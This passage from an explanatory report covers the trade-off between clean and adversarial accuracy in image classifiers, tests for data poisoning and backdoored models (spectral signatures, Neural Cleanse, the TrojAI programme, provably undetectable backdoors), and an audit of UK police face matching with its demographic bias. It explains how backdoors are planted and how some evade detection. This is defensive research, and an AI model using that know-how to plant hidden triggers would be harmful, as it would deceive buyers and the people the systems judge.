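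No way of combining the strong and weak features avoids the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. An example whose strong feature is +1 while its weak features point to −1 could be either an unaltered example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong or an attacked example of class +1. The classifier can't tell these cases apart, so any change that improves its accuracy on one reduces its accuracy on the other. In this task, the strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data wouldn't raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

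Applying this to photographs requires assuming that their robust features fall well short of predicting the label perfectly, and that fragile features fill the gap. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that photographs contain predictive fragile features, but not that an accurate classifier needs them. People seem to classify photographs well without them. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore these features.

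### Whether real images force the trade-off

Yang and colleagues argue that real images differ from the artificial task, where the classes overlap and no classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart under the l-infinity norm, or about 54 levels, while an attacker's usual budget is 8 levels. If every picture of a cat is at least 54 levels from every picture of a dog, a cat picture changed by 8 levels is still closer to the cats. A classifier that chooses the nearest class would then be perfectly accurate and robust.

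In principle this counters the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable on these datasets, but the distances are weaker evidence than they seem. The l-infinity norm measures only the largest difference between corresponding values, and two photographs of different cats can easily differ by 54 levels in at least one value. The classifier in the proof also needs the distance to every possible picture of a cat, but a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover the images in the datasets, not all possible images. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some changes within the budget fool people too.

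*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) offers a third explanation, that a robust classifier may exist but take far too much data to learn. In the paper's artificial task, an example has a row of large features, each either +1 or −1, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to every combination. One extra, tiny feature also gives the label. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right, but an attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. With 22 large features, the table has about 4.2 million entries. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can only guess the rest.

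Photographs are much more regular than an arbitrary table, so this is a worst case, but the evidence from real networks fits it fairly well. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues withstood the attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of new ones, which suggests that it could fit robust behaviour but not generalise it. When they added dropout, a standard technique against memorising, to TRADES, clean accuracy rose slightly and accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. Both could not have risen if the network had already been at a true limit.

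Hesse and colleagues present evidence against the trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness described by Tsipras and colleagues: across 326 models, the two are positively correlated. But these models differ in design, size and dataset, and the correlation may simply reflect that some models are better overall. When Hesse and colleagues compared 11 models with adversarially trained versions, average clean accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. The trade-off is probably not inevitable, but a buyer today should expect a more robust model to be less accurate on clean images.

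### How large the gap is

A paper on a new defence usually reports the hardened network's clean and robust accuracy, but not what an ordinary network would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies that figure for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. One of its two main comparisons pairs each model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, to isolate the effect of adversarial training. The other uses the best ordinary model available by the year the robust model was published, to show how much clean accuracy a user gave up by choosing robustness. CIFAR-100, in the table below, is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

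| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to same architecture | Gap to best of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points | −11.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points | −7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points | −29.4 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −17.8 points |

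The architecture column is the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust. The gap in the last column has several causes, because the best ordinary models are often much larger or trained on far more data. The architecture column is still approximate, because Bunzel found no published accuracy for about half the exact designs and used a close relative instead. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the others barely change. The ordinary scores also come from different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data, which could hide part of the loss.

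The ImageNet figure agrees well with experiments that trained both versions. It is close to the 8-point loss that Hesse and colleagues found, and Liu and colleagues found losses of 5.8 to 11.4 points across seven convolutional networks.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models is also shrinking. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6%, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%, while the best ordinary model improved from 87.5% to 91.0%.

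### Robust models and human judgement

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks that ignore tiny changes, as people do, also sort images as people do. They compared four robust ImageNet models in pairs, using an image generator to search for pictures on which the two models confidently disagreed, such as one that the first labelled a lion and the second a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures. Sixty people each looked at 168 of them and chose between the two models' labels.

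Each model matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Individual participants agreed with the majority of the others at least 85% of the time, so the pictures weren't just ambiguous.

The 50% figure is partly a result of the test's design. On every picture, exactly one of the two models matches a given person, so the average over the four models has to be 50%. A model that classified the pictures the way people do could still have scored about 86%, with the others below 50%, but no model scored well above the rest. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the more robust models did not agree with participants more often.

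The experiment included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show that adversarial training makes agreement worse. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on small images in which people tended to agree with robust networks rather than ordinary ones. The pictures also lie far outside the small perturbation budgets used in adversarial training, which doesn't constrain how a network responds to such images.

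The study also gives paired accuracies for its models, measured on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255. The table shows the four main models and two of the others.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| Swin-B (2022) | 75.3% | 38.8% |
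| ConvNeXt-S (2023) | 75.0% | 53.6% |

The last two have almost equal accuracy on clean images but differ by about 15 points under attack. With 1,000 images the margin of error is about 3 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference under attack.

### Choosing between two models

Suppose an organisation has to choose between the two versions of ConvNeXt-L. The ordinary one labels 84.3% of clean images correctly, and we can assume that it fails on every attacked one. The hardened one labels 78.1% of clean images and about 60% of attacked images correctly. If all errors are equally harmful, the hardened version is the better choice only when more than about 9% of images are attacked, and few systems face a rate that high. But if misclassifying an attacked image does 100 times as much harm as misclassifying a clean one, the hardened version is better once more than about one image in a thousand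 is attacked.

The hardened version may well be worth its extra errors in a filter that screens uploaded files, where attackers can submit as many altered images as they like. It is probably the worse choice for a camera that counts traffic in fog, because nobody has much reason to attack the camera and adversarial training tends to hurt accuracy in fog.

The extra errors may not be spread evenly across classes. Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training widened the differences in performance between classes, so a six-point average loss could be much larger for the class the buyer cares about most. A vendor selling a hardened model should be able to supply an ordinary version of the same network for comparison. By running both on its own images and comparing the results class by class, the buyer could measure how much accuracy the hardened model loses on those images, which can't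 be determined from ImageNet figures.

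## Testing for poisoned data and backdoored models

Buyers who compare a hardened network with an ordinary one on their own images won't learn whether either contains a backdoor, because those images probably don't include the trigger. Detecting a backdoor takes other tests, and the choice of test depends on what the tester has access to. A developer can screen the training images before using them. An organisation that downloads a model often has only its weights, and the customer of an online service can only submit images and see the outputs.

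### Screening the training data

Two of the oldest data tests, both from 2018, examine how a network represents the images, not their pixels. The tester trains a network on the suspect data, records each image's activations in the last hidden layer (the numbers that the final layer turns into scores), and then examines the images one class at a time.

Activation clustering splits the images in each class into two groups with similar activations. Suppose an attacker has put a yellow square on 250 CIFAR-10 pictures and labelled them all "dog". The network learns to predict "dog" from either fur and ears or the square. The images labelled "dog" then split into a group of about 5,000 and a group of about 250, while a clean class tends to split more evenly. A small, well-separated group is worth inspecting, but it isn't proof of tampering, since a class of ships might split the same way if 5%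 of them were submarines.

Spectral signatures, a method from Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry, looks for the direction in which the activations of a class vary most. It scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction, removes the highest scorers and retrains the network. If a share p of the class is poisoned, and the averages of the poisoned and clean images are a distance d apart, the poison adds this much variance along the line between them:

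p × (1 − p) × d²

Say the activations normally have a variance of 1 in every direction and d is 10. With 5% of the class poisoned, the extra variance is 4.75, so that line stands out clearly. With 0.5% poisoned, it is only 0.5, and an ordinary difference, such as that between indoor and outdoor pictures, could easily hide it.

The method also fails when too much of the training set is poisoned. In *SoK*, a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested it on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. Averaged over several attacks and networks, the backdoor still worked 41.4% of the time with 0.5% of the training set poisoned, and 95.3% of the time with 20% poisoned. Part of the reason may be that the poisoned images outnumber the genuine ones in their class. If every poisoned image gets the same label, 20% of the training set is 10,000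 images, or 20 for every genuine image in that class, so a test that removes outliers would remove the genuine images.

Clean-label poisons need a different check, such as deep k-NN, which flags an image when its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. This works well against feature collision, because a dog picture altered to have the features of a fish ends up surrounded by fish pictures. Tests that assume nothing about the data are less reliable. Han and colleagues cite a comparison of five statistical criteria on CIFAR-10, in which none isolated clean images precisely enough and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

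### Cleaning data from a few verified examples

Many data tests need a reference set of images confirmed to be clean, typically 100 to 10,000 of them. Poisoned images that slip into that set can ruin the test. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which five such tests failed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. One of them did worse than guessing with a single poisoned image among 100.

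SAGE, their own method mentioned earlier, relies on a few verified images of both kinds, clean and poisoned. It first trains a network on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. It then compares every suspect image with the verified ones:

poison score = sum of g × e^(τs) / sum of e^(τs)

Both sums run over the verified images. For each one, s is its similarity to the suspect image, and g is 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. A higher τ gives the closest matches more influence. Suppose τ is 10, and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to a verified poison and of 0.7 and 0.5 to two clean images. Its score is 8,103 / (8,103 + 1,097 + 148), or 0.87, which suggests that it is poisoned. SAGE doesn't fit any weights to the verified set, so it can't overfit a small one.

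In the CIFAR-10 tests, SAGE caught nearly all the poisons while discarding less than 2% of the training data, so it removed at most about one clean image for each poison. After this filtering, the targeted attacks succeeded no more than 5% of the time. One rival method suppressed backdoor attacks better, but it discarded so much data that the resulting classifier was less than 50% accurate.

The main difficulty is getting confirmed poisons. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, an expert would have to inspect 100 on average to encounter one, and would also have to recognise it. With 25 poisons, the average rises to 2,000. SAGE therefore seems best suited to use after an incident, when investigators already have some of the attacker's images.

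### Searching a model for its trigger

Screening the data can't reveal a backdoor that somebody created by editing a model's weights, and a downloaded model often comes without its training data. Trigger inversion tests the model itself by starting from a wrong label and searching for a pattern that produces it. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It relies on the fact that making a classifier label every picture "cat" normally takes a large change to each one, but a small sticker is enough if "cat" has a planted trigger.

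For each class t, the tester takes some clean images x and uses gradients to solve:

minimise the average of L(x′, t) + λ × (sum of the values in m)

Here x′ is the image with a pattern p blended in, and the mask m sets how strongly the pattern shows at each pixel, as in the trigger formula given earlier. The first term pushes the model to classify the images as t, and the second keeps the pattern small. The software adjusts λ to find the smallest pattern that still makes the model classify nearly all the images as t.

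Suppose the search gives patterns of 15, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 84, 88, 90 and 95 pixels for ten classes. The median is 79, and the median distance from it is 9. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 13.3. The 15-pixel pattern is 64 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 64 / 13.3 = 4.8. The next smallest pattern has an index of 1.3. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its pattern is unusually small and has an index above 2, so it would flag only the class with the 15-pixel pattern.

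The method looks for one small pattern that works on every image and favours one class or a few. It can miss a trigger such as a sepia tint, whose mask covers the whole picture. If a trigger works only on images of one class, the tester has to search each pair of source and target classes separately, which means 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. Natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted, also cause false alarms.

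Two tools reduce some of these problems. Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, which does most of its scanning on the classes whose patterns are shrinking fastest and cuts scanning time by 62% to 99%. EX-RAY treats a pattern as natural if it merely contains the features that normally distinguish the two classes.

### Analysing the weights

Weight analysis examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. The tester collects models known to be clean or trojaned and summarises each one's weights with figures such as the average, spread and largest values in each layer. The tester then trains a separate classifier on these figures to tell clean models from trojaned ones.

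One simple version uses only the last layer, which has a row of weights for each class. A trigger has to make all kinds of pictures score highly for the target class, so the weights in that class's row tend to have an unusually large sum. This check takes very little computation, but it applies only to triggers that work on images from every class.

A network's neurons have no fixed order, so two networks can behave identically while storing the same weights in different places. This makes a detector that compares weights position by position less reliable. Sorting the weights first can help. The usual measure of success is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. In tests that Reese and colleagues describe, sorting raised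 the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit classifiers but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.81 for a set of vision transformers from TrojAI.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI, the American intelligence programme described earlier, ran the largest comparison of these methods. Its test teams trained 19,264 models for all kinds of tasks and put trojans in about half. In each round, research teams received a public set of labelled models for building a detector. They submitted the detector as a sealed software package, and NIST ran it on hidden models using machines without internet access. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they might have gradually tuned their detectors to the hidden set. NIST held back another set to check for this.

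A detector had to give the probability that each model contained a trojan. At first the main measure was cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Answering 50% every time gives 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. In August 2020, one method from Indiana University ranked the models fairly well, with an AUC of 0.71 (chance is 0.5), but it was so overconfident that its cross-entropy was 6.19. Teams spent a lot of time calibrating their probabilities, so the programme eventually made AUC its main measure.

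The table shows the AUC that three teams reached with trigger inversion on image classifiers. A dash means the final report lists no such result for that team.

| Round | Hidden test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
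| September 2022 | 216 | – | 0.86 | – |

With so few test models, differences of two or three hundredths could be due to chance. The detectors may also have improved even though scores stayed steady, because the programme tried to make each round harder than the last.

A detector with an AUC of about 0.93 can still produce mostly false alarms when trojaned models are rare. Such a detector might catch 80% of trojaned models while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. If half the models are trojaned, as in TrojAI, 89% of its alarms are correct, but if only one in 100 is trojaned, the figure falls to 7%. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine the model more closely, but not enough on its own for a buyer to reject it.

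### Detectors that overfitted

In the February 2021 round, three successive detectors from the Purdue group did very well on the public models and poorly on the hidden ones. The next version met the target, doing better on the hidden models but worse on the public ones. Detectors generally did no better on the hidden test models than on the reserve set, so Reese and colleagues conclude that teams weren't exploiting their repeated submissions.

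Many detectors also worked only on the kind of models they were built for. The test team ran detectors from three consecutive image-classification rounds on the models from all three. One team's detectors from the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but badly on models from the rounds before and after. Some teams' later detectors did better on models from other rounds. An auditor should therefore ask for a detector's results on models from a source its developers had never seen.

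Detection accuracy also varied with the number of classes in the model under test. In September 2022, the better detectors correctly judged 86.9% of models with more than 15 classes, but only 76.2% of models with fewer. One possible reason is that an easier task leaves more of the network's capacity free to hide a backdoor. If the pattern holds, backdoors would be harder to detect in yes-or-no classifiers, such as those that detect weapons. However, an earlier round showed no consistent effect.

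### Why trigger inversion outlasted weight analysis

Weight analysis did at least as well as trigger inversion in two rounds in 2022, then fell behind. The table gives the best AUC for each approach.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

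The August 2022 round used two network designs and one dataset, while the February 2023 round used several designs and several datasets. A weight detector has to learn what clean weights look like, and differences between datasets and designs can easily hide the traces of a trojan. Larger networks make detection harder because they can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes. Trigger inversion depends less on comparisons with other models because it tests the suspect model's behavior.

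Trigger inversion also produces better evidence than a weight detector, which gives only a probability. It gives an auditor a pattern to add to new images to see whether the labels change. Reese and colleagues call the method "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme, especially as models grew.

The main drawback of searching for a trigger is the computation it requires. For TrojAI's object detectors in August 2022, teams had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most suspicious pairs of classes and searching only for polygon-shaped patches. The restriction to polygons suited TrojAI's triggers but might miss others. Attackers can also design backdoors to evade the search. GRASP, an attack that came out of the programme, changes how sharply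 the model responds near the trigger, so that gradients no longer lead the search to it.

### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model is wasteful, so TrojAI also tested ways to repair one. It scored them with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of clean accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts a backdoor's success rate from 95% to 19% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the trigger still works about one time in five.

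Pruning, which deletes suspicious weights, gave poor results in the image-classification repair round of June 2024. After pruning, triggers still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images was 71% for trojaned models and only 51% for clean ones. An SRI method, which corrects the network's internal signals as it processes each image, cut attack success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. But its developers had trained it on 288 similar models, half of them with known trojans, and it leaves the backdoor in the original weights.

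Reese and colleagues conclude that removing trojans completely is still an unsolved problem, because a repair can reduce the threat but can't guarantee that the model is clean. TrojAI's staff could measure the remaining threat only because they had planted the triggers themselves. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate before or after a repair, and may lose accuracy by repairing a model that was never trojaned.

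### Testing only the model's behaviour

Someone who can query a model but can't access its weights or gradients can still check each image as it arrives. STRIP blends the incoming image with many clean ones and uses entropy to measure how spread out the classifier's probabilities are. Entropy is 0 when the classifier is completely certain and 2 bits when it is split evenly among four classes. Blending an ordinary picture of a dog with pictures of ships and frogs usually makes the classifier less certain. If the image contains a trigger that shows through every blend and keeps forcing the same label, the entropy stays close to 0.

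STRIP can detect an image that contains a trigger, but it can't show that a model has no backdoor before a triggered image appears. Abbasi and colleagues note that such checks add delay and false positives, and that triggers that vary from image to image or survive transformation can evade them. At a border gate with 10,000 daily travellers, a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 100 honest people a day.

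### What researchers tested 183 defences against

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The most common attacks in these tests were BadNets patches and simple blended patterns, and the newest of the five most-used attacks dated from 2021. Few tests used clean-label attacks. About 58% of the papers covered an attacker who knew about the defence, and only about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

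They then retested about 15 of the defences in more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing. The table shows results for five of these defences on CIFAR-100, averaged over several networks and attacks.

| Defence | What it does | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | Attack success, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Removes outlying training images | 69.1% | 57.9% | 63.5% |
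| Scale-Up | Checks images during use | 62.4% | 63.2% | 62.4% |
| Neural attention distillation | Retrains a finished model on clean images | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% |
| Trap and Replace | Confines the backdoor to part of the network, then replaces that part | 55.3% | 55.2% | 18.1% |
| Meta-Sift | Selects clean training images | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% |

Meta-Sift left a nearly useless classifier here, but on ImageNet it was the only defence that worked well, with an accuracy of about 71% and an attack success rate of at most 0.7%. Results on one dataset are therefore a poor predictor of results on another. Results also vary by chance. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

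In a test on ten poisoned models, Neural Cleanse and two other trigger-inversion methods generally detected successful patch attacks but missed successful attacks by Narcissus, a clean-label method. The test included no clean models, so it could not measure a false positive rate.

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably understates what several could do. They retested fewer than a tenth of the defences they reviewed. Nobody knows how well most of the others would protect a large classifier of realistic photographs against a recent clean-label attack, or what drawbacks they would have.

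### Guarantees against a fixed number of poisoned images

A developer who controls training can get a guarantee against poisoning without having to identify the poisoned images. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced one method for doing this, deep partition aggregation, in 2020. It divides the training images into groups, using a fixed rule based on each image's content, and trains one classifier on each group. The classifiers then vote on every new image.

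Suppose 250 classifiers, each trained on a separate group of images, vote on a picture of a stop sign: 150 choose "stop", 70 choose "speed limit" and 30 choose something else. A poisoned image added to the training set falls into only one group, so it can change only one vote. At worst, it moves that vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the lead of 80 by 2. After 39 such changes the count is 111 to 109, and after 40 it is tied at 110. Adding up to 39 images therefore cannot change the label, whatever they contain. Altering an existing image can move it to another group and so change two votes, which means the label is guaranteed against only 19 altered images.

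Getting this guarantee lowers accuracy. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 250 groups leaves each classifier only 200 images to learn from, and weak classifiers rarely agree by a wide margin. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, while the patch backdoor described earlier used 250. The guarantee also means only that the poison won't change the predicted label, which may be wrong anyway, and it can't help someone who buys a finished model.

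### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Detecting backdoors in finished models has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir prove two main results, each under a cryptographic assumption.

The first concerns a tester who can only query the model. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A dishonest supplier takes a clean classifier and adds a component that reads a faint pattern in each image, such as the lowest bits of the pixel values. If the pattern contains a valid signature, the component changes the label. Otherwise the model gives the same output as the clean classifier. The supplier can sign any image by changing it very slightly, but a tester would have to forge a signature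 to see any difference. If one pattern in 2¹²⁸ were valid, a tester making a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have about a one in ten trillion chance of finding it.

The second result covers testers who can see the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple method in which the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. The supplier draws the first layer's numbers from a distribution with a secret regularity. To detect it, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which amounts to finding a periodic pattern hidden in what looks like noise. The proof assumes that no efficient method can do this. Nobody has proved either result's assumption, but much of modern cryptography relies on the first. A fast solution to continuous learning with errors would give a fast quantum method for lattice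 problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

The other tests are still useful despite these proofs. An attacker who only poisons images can't use either construction, because both require control over how the model is built. A buyer who can inspect the network might also notice the added signature check. Reese and colleagues make a similar point about backdoors in a network's architecture, which a buyer can look for by comparing the model with the standard published design. Inspection is less help against the second construction, but that proof covers a much simpler training method than modern image classifiers use. For modern classifiers, the buyer could supply the random numbers used in training, but confirming that the supplier used them would require repeating the training or demanding a cryptographic proof.

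A buyer may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding a little random noise to an image would destroy a signature hidden in its lowest bits, though a supplier could respond by using a pattern that survives noise. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that mitigation could avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection. TrojAI added its repair rounds partly for that reason.

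## How public bodies' image-recognition systems are audited now

An audit is an independent examination of a system against stated criteria that ends in a reported judgement. A vendor that measures its own product's clean accuracy is testing it rather than auditing it, because the vendor has a stake in the result and doesn't have to define failure in advance. The table compares audits with three activities often confused with them.

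| Activity | Who usually conducts it | Criteria | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A developer, buyer or laboratory | None needed, since the product is a measurement | Anything from outputs alone to all the weights | Whoever paid for it |
| Red-team exercise | Specialists acting as attackers | An attacker's goal, such as getting past a passport gate | Whatever the threat model allows | Usually the developer or operator |
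| Certification | An accredited body | A published standard | The documents and samples that the standard calls for | Buyers see the certificate, but rarely the evidence |
| Audit | Someone independent of the developer and operator | A law, standard or stated policy | Records, staff and sometimes the model | The operator, and often a parliament or the public |

An audit can include any of the other three. Agencies and vendors use these terms loosely, so a document with "audit" in its title may contain only a test or only a review of paperwork. British police face searches illustrate the differences, because a laboratory has tested the software, inspectors have examined how officers use it, and a regulator has audited how forces handle the data.

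### The face matcher behind the Police National Database

Police in the UK can compare a face from a security camera, phone or doorbell with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the system. The software, made by Cognitec, returns a list of possible matches. A trained operator has to compare the faces by eye, and an investigating officer has to look for other evidence before acting.

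The Home Office, the British interior ministry, commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, and published the results in December 2025. According to the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the test used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Some photographs imitated custody pictures. Others were selfies or were taken with a police-style smartphone or an ordinary digital camera. The laboratory searched for these faces in a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

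The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had another photograph in the gallery. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 searches (99.9%) and second in two, and the software couldn't process the image in the remaining one. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers after removing their photographs from the gallery, so that any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

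| Threshold | Searches for absent people that returned somebody | Searches that missed a person who was in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 8.1% |

The 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 averages very different rates across groups. The false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

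Raising the threshold to 0.90 got rid of the false positives, but the software then missed some groups more than others. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers in the gallery, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers, a disparity that an auditor who looked only at false positives would not detect.

The differences between groups are real, but their exact size is uncertain. The 3,914 searches came from only 401 people, and if someone resembles a stranger in the gallery, several of their photographs may produce the same false match. The rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. The 0.04% rate for white people has a standard error as large as the rate itself, so a claim that one group's rate is 100 times another's is very imprecise.

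The rates also depend on the gallery. The real database is over 100 times as large as the test gallery and has a different ethnic mix. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the search image, so the number of faces from that group matters most. If the real database had the same ethnic mix as the arrest figures the laboratory cites (about 82% white and 10% Black), it would hold about 260 times as many white faces as the test gallery and 30 times as many Black faces. If each comparison also carried the same independent risk as in the test, the false positive rate at 0.80 would be about 10% for white people and 82% for Black people.

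This calculation is crude because comparisons between similar faces aren't independent. But it suggests that both groups' rates are much worse in the real database than in the test, while the ratio between them could be much smaller.

### The dispute over the threshold

The Home Office said that, at the threshold police use, the software returned a match in over 99% of searches where the right person was in the gallery. It also said that the software was more likely to return false candidates from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council both refused to disclose the threshold.

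In the laboratory's table, the software found the right person 99.0% of the time at a threshold of 0.80, and more often at lower thresholds. A figure of "over 99%" therefore suggests that police use a threshold of about 0.80 or below, or none at all. These are the same settings at which the laboratory found frequent false positives and large differences between groups.

Police chiefs had known about the problem for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey reported for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian that the chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold to reduce it. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. According to the chiefs' documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

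Most of the candidates lost in that fall may have been the wrong people, in which case the police lost very little. Or the threshold may have removed many correct matches, because a grainy still from a security camera gets a lower similarity score than a volunteer's clear photograph. The laboratory's test doesn't show which happened, because it included no security camera footage. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in that test lost only about 7 points of correct matches, but the laboratory warns that scores change with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold.

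To find out, the police would need to record how many candidates investigators later confirmed at each threshold. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that only about 2% of 4,006 searches in 2023–24 gave a positive match. This isn't an error rate either, because many of the other searches were presumably for people with no photograph on file.

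The affair also shows why it matters who sees the result of a test. The laboratory was independent, but its client decided when anyone else could read the findings. Home Office ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 and officials had the final report in April 2025, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The public did not see the report until December. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only a week or so before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given her office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

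The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia for a new national matching service. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's second test reports that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant demographic variation. That is encouraging, but the benefit depends on police choosing one of those settings and keeping it, and in 2024 forces kept such a setting for only a few weeks.

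A test result also applies only to the version tested. The police used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, and the company told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that version 5.9 uses an upgraded algorithm.

### No manipulated images

The laboratory tested no manipulated images, such as morphed photographs or pictures with adversarial perturbations, and nobody in its test set wore patterned glasses or a printed mask. A few volunteers may have worn sunglasses or hats, which the rules allowed in some pictures, but nobody tried to deceive the software.

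The test wasn't designed to measure corruption robustness either. Photographers took another picture if the first was out of focus or the volunteer's eyes were closed. The laboratory then cropped the photographs to the head and shoulders, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. For 28 images with odd results, staff could mark the position of the eyes by hand and run the search again, as a police operator might.

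The 99.9% figure is clean accuracy on good photographs. The Home Office had asked the laboratory about accuracy and fairness between groups, so this limit isn't a fault in the laboratory's work. But the result isn't evidence that the system is secure, or that it works as well on a blurred face in a dark street.

The most plausible attacker on this system is probably a suspect who wants to stay off the candidate list and can choose what to wear in front of a camera. Getting an altered picture into the gallery would be harder, because the police take the custody photographs themselves. A test of robust accuracy would have to start with a threat model like this, and the published evaluation doesn't contain one.

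### Inspecting how officers use the matches

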